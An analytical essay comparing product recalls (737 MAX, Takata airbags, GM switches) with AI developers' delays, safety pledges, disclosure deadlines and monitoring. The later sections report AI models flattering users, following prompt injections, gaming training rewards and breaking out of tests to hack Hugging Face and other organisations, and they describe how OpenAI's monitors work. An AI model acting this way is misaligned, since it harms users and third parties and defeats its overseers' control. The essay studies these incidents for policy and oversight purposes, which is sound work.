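| Time from the recall report to a final repair | Share of recalls | Share of recalled vehicles | Average vehicles per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | 79% | 53% | 22,000 |
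| 2 to 6 months | 15% | 26% | 56,000 |
| 6 to 12 months | 5% | 17% | 118,000 |
| More than a year | 1% | 4% | 146,000 |

Only 6 percent of recalls took more than six months to get a final repair, but they covered about a fifth of the vehicles. Some of that time went on making and shipping parts rather than finding a repair. Companies may also have designed some of the quick repairs before they announced the recalls. But the figures suggest that an unknown fix is not the usual reason for a long recall delay. The faults in the Boeing 737 MAX and Takata's airbags are exceptions that more closely resemble Tern's.

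On 29 October 2018, a nearly new 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Within days, Boeing knew that a faulty sensor had probably caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how pilots should respond, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the procedure mandatory. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that neither Boeing nor the FAA called this a recall, although the consumer advocate Ralph Nader later called for one. The procedure was a stopgap, because it relied on pilots to overcome a fault that was still in the aircraft.

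In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Boeing had told American Airlines' pilots in November that the change might take about six weeks. The new software wasn't ready on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people. The next day, the FAA said it expected to require the software by April, and on 13 March it grounded the aircraft.

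The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after the grounding and two years after the six-week estimate. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the new software in a simulator had found another problem involving the flight computer. Boeing then redesigned the system so that the aircraft's two flight computers would check each other. The FAA also required changes to wiring and pilot training. The two years therefore included more than rewriting MCAS, but airlines needed an estimate of the whole job to know when they could fly their aircraft safely.

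The decision to keep flying looked reasonable only if the estimates of the repair time and the risk were both roughly right. Fifteen crashes over several decades comes to one every few years, and the fleet in 2018 was a small fraction of its planned size, so on those assumptions a six-week wait would have added little risk. But the fix was late, the stopgap failed after less than 18 weeks, and the fleet was grounded only after the second crash. A company that keeps a faulty product in use because a fix is coming soon should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the fix is late.

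For years, nobody could say why some of Takata's airbag inflators exploded. Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars with the inflators in November 2008. Takata blamed errors at particular factories, so each early recall covered only the batches it thought were affected, and inflators outside those batches kept exploding.

The cause turned out to be the inflators' design. They contained ammonium nitrate, which deteriorates over years of exposure to moisture and repeated temperature changes, and then burns too fast. In May 2016, after three independent investigations had supported this explanation, NHTSA ordered Takata to recall another 35 to 40 million inflators. The United States recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators.

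Carmakers couldn't wait for a permanent repair, because old Takata inflators in hot, humid places were already killing people. Some carmakers installed new inflators of the same basic type. These would also deteriorate, but for several years they were much safer than the old ones. Owners then had to come back for a second replacement. NHTSA set priorities so that the cars at greatest risk got parts first.

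Interim replacements like these make sense when the stopgap fails slowly and predictably, as long as the owner comes back. The early recalls were worse, because they treated a design fault as a production fault. If Takata had admitted that it didn't know the cause, carmakers would have had reason to suspect every inflator of that type. Takata also wasn't wholly honest about its uncertainty. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data.

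### A cheap part that GM took a decade to recall

GM's faulty ignition switch is the clearest case in which the difficulty of the fix can't explain the delay. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. A better part cost about a dollar more. GM received reports of the problem from around 2004 but didn't begin the recall until February 2014. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the switch.

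In a 2014 report for GM's board, the lawyer Anton Valukas found that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers, not a safety problem, because they didn't realise that it would disable the airbags. They considered several repairs in 2005 but rejected them because of concerns about cost and effectiveness. Different committees discussed the fault over the years, but none took responsibility for it.

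In 2006, the engineer in charge of the switch approved a stronger one but didn't change its part number. Investigators later noticed that newer cars had fewer of these accidents and couldn't understand why, because the records listed the same part number. GM had a working fix in production for more than seven years before it recalled the older cars. When Congress questioned GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, in 2014, she said, "I cannot tell you why it took so long" (quoted in Astvansh, Ball and Josefy).

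GM's failure does not easily fit a model in which a company weighs the profit from silence against the cost of a recall, because Valukas found no evidence that senior managers had knowingly traded safety for money. But organisational confusion and financial incentives can reinforce each other. If admitting a defect early is costly and nobody is punished for leaving a question open, a company has little reason to reorganise so that the question gets answered.

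The firm that Mao, Dong and Lee describe investigates slowly because a quick answer would cost it money. GM's managers may never have made that calculation, but in both cases outsiders would have seen much the same long investigation with no definite end. This is a reason to be careful with statistical evidence of strategic delay. It is also a reason for a company to give one person the authority to declare a fault a safety problem, which removes one cause of delay whatever the others are.

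### What applies to AI models

An AI developer has the same kind of private knowledge as a carmaker, and probably more of it. Car owners can file complaints in a public database, and a broken part stays broken for others to inspect. But a customer whose files Tern has altered may not notice, and may be unable to reproduce the error.

The finding about investigation is the most relevant part of Mao, Dong and Lee's model here. If Tern's laboratory has already decided to release the AI model whatever it learns, reading the 40 logs closely can only give it knowledge that will look bad later. An outsider could therefore learn something from how hard the laboratory investigates before deciding whether to delay.

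The laboratory also has one less reason than a carmaker to hurry. Each car sold adds to the cost of a recall, because a mechanic has to repair it. Retraining Tern costs about $50 million in compute whether it has a thousand customers or a million. In the model, then, only the compensation part of *c* grows with sales, not the repair part. Since Tern's maker would bear less than a seventh of the damage from a serious incident, its financial incentive to act early is fairly weak.

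A penalty for going first could also affect AI developers, since the first to announce a fault invites questions about how careful it has been, and the others can then say that the problem is common. But car recalls cluster because dozens of companies make announcements all year. There are only a few leading AI developers, so one could wait much longer for another to go first than the car figures imply, which is about two months.

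A developer that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours and later give every customer the repaired version. Carmakers can't do this with most defects. For each year's recalls from 2014 to 2024, owners had an average of only 61 to 73 percent of the vehicles repaired, according to NHTSA. Delays in providing a repair lower that share further. *Is Time of the Essence?* (Verghese, Peng and colleagues, 2026) finds that having many dealers helps less with getting cars repaired when owners wait a long time to hear that a repair is available.

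Carmakers increasingly repair recalled cars with remote software updates. These updates provided all or part of the repair in recalls covering about 21 million vehicles between 2021 and 2025, roughly 14 percent of the total. Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox have also recalled self-driving systems. Those recalls are a closer comparison for AI models than an ignition switch recall is, because the fault can lie in how the software behaves on the road, but there have been too few to support statistics like those for ordinary cars.

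A product that can be withdrawn may still be hard to do without. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX in a day, but airlines had to do without it for 20 months. A hospital that had built its records system around Tern might face similar disruption if the model were withdrawn. A recall is harder for a developer that has published a model's weights than for a carmaker, which can find most of its customers.

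Recalls are often delayed because a carmaker has to work out which cars contain a faulty part. This is less important for AI, because every copy of Tern has the same weights and so has the same fault, as with a design flaw in a toy. But engineers can cut open a brake disc and see the crack, whereas they can't yet look inside a model and see the cause of most faults in its behaviour.

The recall figures are least informative about whether a fix will last. Once GM installed the stronger switch in a car, the old fault didn't return. But Tern's successor will come from a new round of training, and it could overreach even if the retrained Tern never does. Takata's interim inflators are the nearest equivalent, though their makers knew roughly how long the inflators would last. If the successor does overreach, a fair measure of the laboratory's delay would start on the day testers first saw the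 fault in Tern.

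## Deciding in advance when to stop and fix

GM's engineers had not agreed on when a stalling car became a safety defect, so the question stayed open for years. Before a fault appears, an AI developer can settle such questions by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a stated safety measure if a stated condition is met.

### Why the plan changes when the fault appears

Suppose that a year before Tern's release, several hospitals offer contracts worth $80 million in profit, provided they believe the laboratory will retrain any model that often exceeds its permissions. The laboratory thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Tern will have this fault. Retraining would cost $200 million and reduce the laboratory's own expected losses by $40 million, for a net cost of $160 million. On average, promising to retrain is worth $80 million − 0.25 × $160 million, or $40 million,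 so the laboratory should make the promise.

A year later, the testers find the fault. The hospitals have already signed, so the laboratory keeps the $80 million whatever it does, and retraining would only cost it $160 million. Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent, because it is best when the firm makes it but not when the firm has to carry it out. Hospitals that expect this won't sign, so the laboratory is worse off for being free to change its mind. To get them to sign, it has to make breaking its promise to retrain cost more than $160 million.

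The laboratory doesn't know in advance how much breaking its promise would have to cost to make it keep its word, because it doesn't know how hard the fix will be. If the net cost of retraining could be $60 million or $360 million, and breaking the promise costs $160 million, the laboratory will retrain only if the fix is easy.

A promise also needs a trigger that outsiders can observe. Suppose the laboratory must retrain if Tern exceeds its limits in more than 20 of 2,000 tasks (1 percent). A model with a true rate of 1.2 percent would pass by luck about 24 percent of the time. If the laboratory could run five fresh sets of tasks and report only the best result, the model would pass about 75 percent of the time. The promise therefore has to specify who runs the test and how often.

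Finally, the laboratory has to say what it will do if the fix fails. A promise to pause until the problem is fixed means pausing forever if there is no fix, and few people would expect a company to do that.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

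Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, argued that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree on policies like this, because they only had to agree that certain conditions would justify a pause. He also thought such policies weren't enough without regulation, which he expected to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

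The trigger became harder for outsiders to check. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. It had good reason to change, since fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, but the new approach relied more on the company's judgement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

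Anthropic could also break the promise easily, because its board could change the policy. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its next safety level so that it no longer covered certain insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the threats the standard was meant to address didn't depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but when a company changes a promise about a week before it takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing a mistake or avoiding the commitment.

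Anthropic did better on what would happen if the safeguards failed. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay complained that the original policy gave no length for a pause or conditions for restarting. By version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to use interim measures if it couldn't meet a required standard. If those were inadequate, it would replace the deployed model with a less capable one or, for a security failure, delete the model's weights.

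Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. In the current version (2026), the company says that the risk to society depends on all developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

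The policy now has two promises to delay. Both depend on rivals and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it may end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

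Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to skip a fix is greatest. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so few may ever have a clear lead. And if every developer promised to match careful competitors, each could wait for proof that all the others were safe, so none would have to go first.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* said that moving from an unconditional to a conditional promise was a massive change, and argued that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. Version 2 did have a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. But this was an exception to a duty to pause, whereas the new policy requires a pause only in special cases.

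Anthropic's argument is strongest in the situation Tan modelled, where a rival is sure to deploy an equally dangerous system. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen." It gave up the pledge two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. The timing fits the theory that promises become less attractive as they come closer to binding, though it doesn't prove that this was the motive. Anthropic did change the rule openly, which was better than breaking it in secret.

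In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it later delayed training though none of these promises required it to. Dropping the pledge didn't stop Anthropic from pausing, but it made the company's pauses harder for customers and rivals to predict.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

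This trigger is clearer than Anthropic's because a rival's release is easier to observe than its secret progress, though OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. The exception also makes more sense for some faults than for others. A second source of dangerous instructions may add little harm if criminals can already get them from a rival's model, but Tern's deletions of customers' files add to the damage even if a rival's agent deletes files too. If several developers had such exceptions, one careless release could lead each of them to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

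OpenAI had earlier made a promise that did not depend on rivals' actions or test results. In July 2023, the company announced a team for "superalignment", the control of AI much smarter than people, and promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to the problem over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI—but never delivered* (2024), citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received the promised amount. Altman replied to Leike's criticisms that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

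Outsiders couldn't check the promise, because OpenAI published neither its total compute nor the team's share. The promise also didn't specify how much compute the team should have received by any given date. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the promise would have mattered less over time. If a company's compute triples every year, 20 percent of what it has today is less than 1 percent of what it will have in three years.

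Spending promises avoid the argument over whether a fault is serious enough to trigger action. They suit research that should begin before anyone finds a fault, as long as an auditor can see the accounts.

### Proposals to slow down together

If competition makes it hard for companies to keep their promises, they could make those promises jointly. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did, and OpenAI followed.

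On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No law enforces the accord, and it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, but the external auditors could make it easier to tell when a trigger for stopping has been met.

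Both Anthropic and OpenAI went further on 30 November. Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors without people, and control of the overall pace. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and that a regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones. People inside the company can easily check whether it keeps that promise, because the length of the wait doesn't depend on how hard any fix is.

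OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

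OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and different laboratories could measure it on the same text. But it measures capability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how often they exceed their permissions. Developers could use it to decide when to look for faults, but not to check whether they had fixed them.

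Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had warned in October that getting every leading developer to agree would be hard. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

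Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it can be enforced effectively. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company determined to evade the rules could comply with them by writing a risk report that revealed little. He adds that evaluators haven't received the full access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

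California's SB 53 illustrates his concern. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is not the document the state enforces. A $1 million fine would also do little to offset the $160 million that the laboratory in the hospital example would save by breaking its promise.

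### Deadlines for repairing software

Software companies have long worked to deadlines that outside researchers set for fixing security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw often tells the vendor privately, then publishes the details after a fixed period, whether or not the vendor has issued a patch.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the best length for this period. Vendors typically patch later than society would want, because customers bear much of the loss from an attack. Publication helps attackers, but the prospect of it makes the vendor patch sooner. A planner should therefore give the vendor less time than the vendor would choose. A longer period also doesn't always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner should shorten the period further.

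Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that once a flaw was public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. If that daily chance were otherwise constant, and half of all patches were ready within 100 days without disclosure, half would be ready within about 40 days with it. An earlier version of the study estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, unlike the carmakers in Eilert and colleagues' study.

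These numbers measure the effect of publication more directly than the effect of a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Of the 376 flaws Project Zero had reported under the deadline since 2019, vendors had fixed 93 percent and declined to fix 14. The data include no comparison group without a deadline, so other improvements in vendors' work may explain part of the change.

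For AI, the right period depends on what outsiders could do with the news. Customers who learned that Tern misuses passwords could remove its access to them, and attackers would gain little, so a short period would be best. Publishing a way to make a model give weapons instructions would help attackers immediately, while most potential victims could do nothing.

A period of secrecy also has to be long enough for defenders to use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that gives selected defenders early access to a model before releasing it to everyone. If defenders finish their preparations at rate μ and adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, the chance that a head start of length τ works is

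μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's baseline, adversaries take about a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders took an average of three months to get ready, a three-month head start would work 57 percent of the time and a six-month one 74 percent. No head start, however long, would work more than 81 percent of the time, because some adversaries would find a substitute before the defenders were ready.

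### When the clock should start

A deadline is easy to evade if the firm decides when the clock starts. American rules differ on this.

| Product | What starts the clock | Time allowed to report | Dates the firm is asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs | Receiving information that a batch on the market may be contaminated or fail its specification | 3 working days | In a recall, the date and circumstances of discovery |
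| Cars | Deciding that a defect affects safety | 5 working days | A dated history of the events behind the decision |
| Other consumer products | Getting information that reasonably suggests a substantial hazard | 24 hours, after an investigation that should take no more than 10 working days | When and how the firm got the information |
| Advanced AI models in California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The date of the incident |

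The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks a recalling firm for the date it discovered the problem. This request is part of the agency's guidelines on voluntary recalls, so it is weaker than the mandatory three-day rule. NHTSA does not ask for a single awareness date, so recall researchers had to infer one.

When the deadline clock starts matters more than how many days it allows. A carmaker that hasn't decided whether a defect affects safety can argue that its five days haven't begun, although regulators can dispute this. GM paid a $35 million fine in 2014 for reporting its ignition switch defect too late, a small sum for a company of its size. Starting the clock when information arrives, as the drug rule does, removes much of the incentive to keep investigating that Mao, Dong and Lee found. The consumer product rule directly limits how long an investigation can take.

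California's AI rule covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but probably not Tern's 40 test runs. To copy the drug rule, a regulator would count the time limit from when a developer's tests first showed a specified rate of overreach. Such a rule could discourage testing, so the regulator would also need to require the tests.

### Testing before full release

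A regulator could also control the release itself. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose doing this in two stages. The regulator first either approves a model or limits it to a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it approves the model for everyone or withdraws it.

Suppose using a model is worth *u* to each user, and each user imposes an expected harm of *e* on the developer and on each of *N* households. The public gains from an immediate full release only if *e* is at most *u*/(*N* + 1). An unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the model whenever *e* is at most *u*.

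Making the developer pay for all the harm would correct this if everyone agreed about the risk. But suppose the model is worth 10 to each user, and total harm will be either 4 or 20 per user. The regulator thinks these are equally likely, for an average of 12, so it expects a full release to lose 2 per user. An optimistic developer puts the chance of the higher figure at one in eight, for an average of 6. Even if it has to pay for all the harm, it expects to gain 4 per user, so it releases the model to everyone.

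A trial on a tenth of households would have an expected loss of only 0.2 per household. If it revealed the true harm, the regulator would approve the model half the time, for a gain of 6 per household, and otherwise withdraw it. The average gain in the next period would therefore be 3 per household.

A tax charged in advance could produce the same result if the regulator knew what the developer believed, since the regulator would tax optimists more. But developers would then pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the two-stage rule doesn't need this information. It also avoids broken promises, because the regulator decides again after the trial and the developer can't overrule that decision.

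The rule requires a trial that can be reversed, so it wouldn't work for a model whose weights are public. It also assumes that the regulator's beliefs are a good guide to the public interest and that the trial reveals the model's real behaviour, which is less likely if the model can recognise tests. Guerreiro and colleagues consider only one developer, so no rival gains during the trial. They also leave out repair, although a regulator that found a fault would often have to decide how long to let the developer work on it.

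### Deadlines when there may be no fix

Suppose the team in the stopping-rule example has a three-month deadline and misses it. The team would have only a 19 percent chance of succeeding in another three months, so an automatic extension would usually be wasted. An extension makes more sense if tests show the fault is shrinking.

Deadlines can also encourage fixes that only appear to work. If a test passes 30 percent of fixes that don't work, and a team tries five of them before the deadline, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. This is another reason to have outsiders run the final test.

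Developers can meet research deadlines they set themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027, to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the goal, because progress on a research problem is hard to predict, but says it did so on 6 October. However, it chose a goal for which it already had a technical plan and judged the result itself, so this is little evidence that a deadline would help with a fault nobody knows how to fix.

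A disclosure deadline can make companies plan for a flaw they can't completely fix. This happened with Spectre, a family of flaws in the basic design of computer processors. Researchers told the chipmakers in June 2017, and the flaws became public in January 2018, well after the usual 90 days. Software updates limited the attacks, though they often slowed the computer down, but they couldn't remove the cause from existing chips, and researchers kept finding new variants.

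Under American law, a car manufacturer must repair a recalled vehicle, replace it or refund its price. If it chooses to repair the vehicle but doesn't do so adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price, less depreciation. So owners have a remedy even if engineers never find a repair, and the manufacturer pays more if it waits.

Anthropic will assess its progress in January 2027 and extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. This plan leaves open what Anthropic would do if progress never became satisfactory.

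The laboratory could promise that if outside testers still find overreach in more than 1 percent of new tasks after eight weeks, it will sell Tern only to customers whose own systems enforce the permissions. It could keep that promise even if the fault could not be fixed.

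## When AI developers have acted on known faults

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty model update three days after releasing it. Developers still sell web-browsing AI agents that have a weakness made public in 2022. The pauses and the cancelled release of 2026 fall between these extremes. Comparing the dates gives some idea of whether developers act because a fix is easy, the public has found out, competition allows it, or they have promised to.

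Most dates in the table come from the companies themselves. Dashes mark dates and costs that are unknown.

| Episode | Fault found | Public since | What the developer did | Reported cost | Normal work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | By 28 April 2025 | April 2025, through users | Restored the previous version | – | 29 April 2025 for free users |
| Prompt injection (several developers) | 2022 | 2022 | Sold browsing agents with stopgaps | – | Sales never stopped |
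| Reward gaming in training (Anthropic) | February 2026 | August 2026 | Discarded part of a training run | Three days of training | – |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, through the victim | Stopped risky research work, then paused some training | Two weeks of training on coming products | 28 August 2026 for the largest run |
| Intrusions during tests (Anthropic) | – | 30 July 2026 | Halted outside cyber evaluations, paused riskier training environments | Several weeks | – |
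| Research model reached the internet (OpenAI) | 20 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | 1 October 2026 |
| Overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 28 September 2026, through the press | Cancelled an October release | The release | – |
| Safeguards below a new standard (Anthropic) | – | 26 October 2026 | Moved the next model's pretraining from November to January | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

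### A rollback in three days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that complaints were soon widespread, including that the model supported outright delusions.

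OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. Altman announced the next day that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI was able to protect its users within three days largely because the remedy was easy. It still had the old model and ran ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could switch versions without asking customers to do anything. It also had a product to sell throughout. But the rollback was a stopgap that didn't fix the cause, which lay in OpenAI's training methods. That repair took longer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists the work that remained, which included changing the training techniques, adding guardrails for honesty and letting more users test models before release.

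Public exposure also seems to have mattered. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said privately that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. After the launch, public complaints led OpenAI to roll the model back within days. But a few testers' unease is weaker evidence than thousands of conversations, so even a company that didn't care about publicity could have reacted differently to the two.

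No earlier promise required the rollback, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't cover sycophancy.

### A public fault that nobody has fixed

Prompt injection has been widely publicized but remains unfixed. An agent that reads a web page or an email receives it as text, as it does its user's instructions, so an attacker can hide instructions there and the model may follow them. Developers can train a model to follow such instructions less often, but they have no reliable way to make it treat everything on a page as information only. The danger grows with the agent's access. For example, an agent that can use someone's email account can delete or forward the messages in it.

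When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. That December, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

Anthropic published success rates for attacks on its browsing agent. In August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6 percent of its tests without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November, it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model with better safeguards, which it called still a meaningful risk. The tests weren't identical, and Anthropic has since replaced both models, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of progress than to the current risk.

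An attack success rate of 1 percent protects an occasional user much better than a frequent target. If an agent faces ten attacks, each with an independent 11.2 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 70 percent. At 1 percent per attack, that chance is about 10 percent for ten attacks and 63 percent for a hundred. Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker who finds one that works can use it on many people.

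The difficulty of fixing the fault explains this timing better than publicity does. A developer that waited for a complete fix might never release a browsing agent, so in practice developers had to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Anthropic first offered its agent to 1,000 customers, barred it from some kinds of website and made it ask before taking risky actions. OpenAI let users run Atlas's agent without logging it in to their accounts. These measures limit the damage a successful attack can do, so they remain partly useful even if the fault can't be fixed.

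Competition could also explain the release dates. Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI all released browsing agents or browsers with agents in the second half of 2025. If one of them had held back, it would have left the market to the others, whose products would still have had the fault. We can't tell from the dates whether the developers would have waited longer without rivals, since the fault would have been just as hard to fix.

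### OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so it had no chance to keep the attack secret.

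OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several measures the company took. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that let them run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

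A prior commitment played some part in OpenAI's decision to expand its monitoring. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, a threshold it had already defined in its Preparedness Framework. It then began monitoring all work in which Astra used tools. Until that summer, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and research that used tools.

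But the framework doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework, and that the changes came as several laboratories faced more scrutiny over models that had escaped their tests. OpenAI's own explanation was that it needed time to meet higher standards than the framework's.

The new monitoring system's detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

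OpenAI's rule requires a pause when there is doubt, whereas GM responded to doubt with more discussion. The rule's weakness is that an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects a possible problem.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but the only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Over a year, that is enough to run the same work for another 73 days, while stopping all of that work for 11 days would idle only 11 days' worth. Permanent monitoring may well use more computing power than the pause left idle, although it doesn't delay a new model by weeks as the pause did.

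### Anthropic's halted tests

Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

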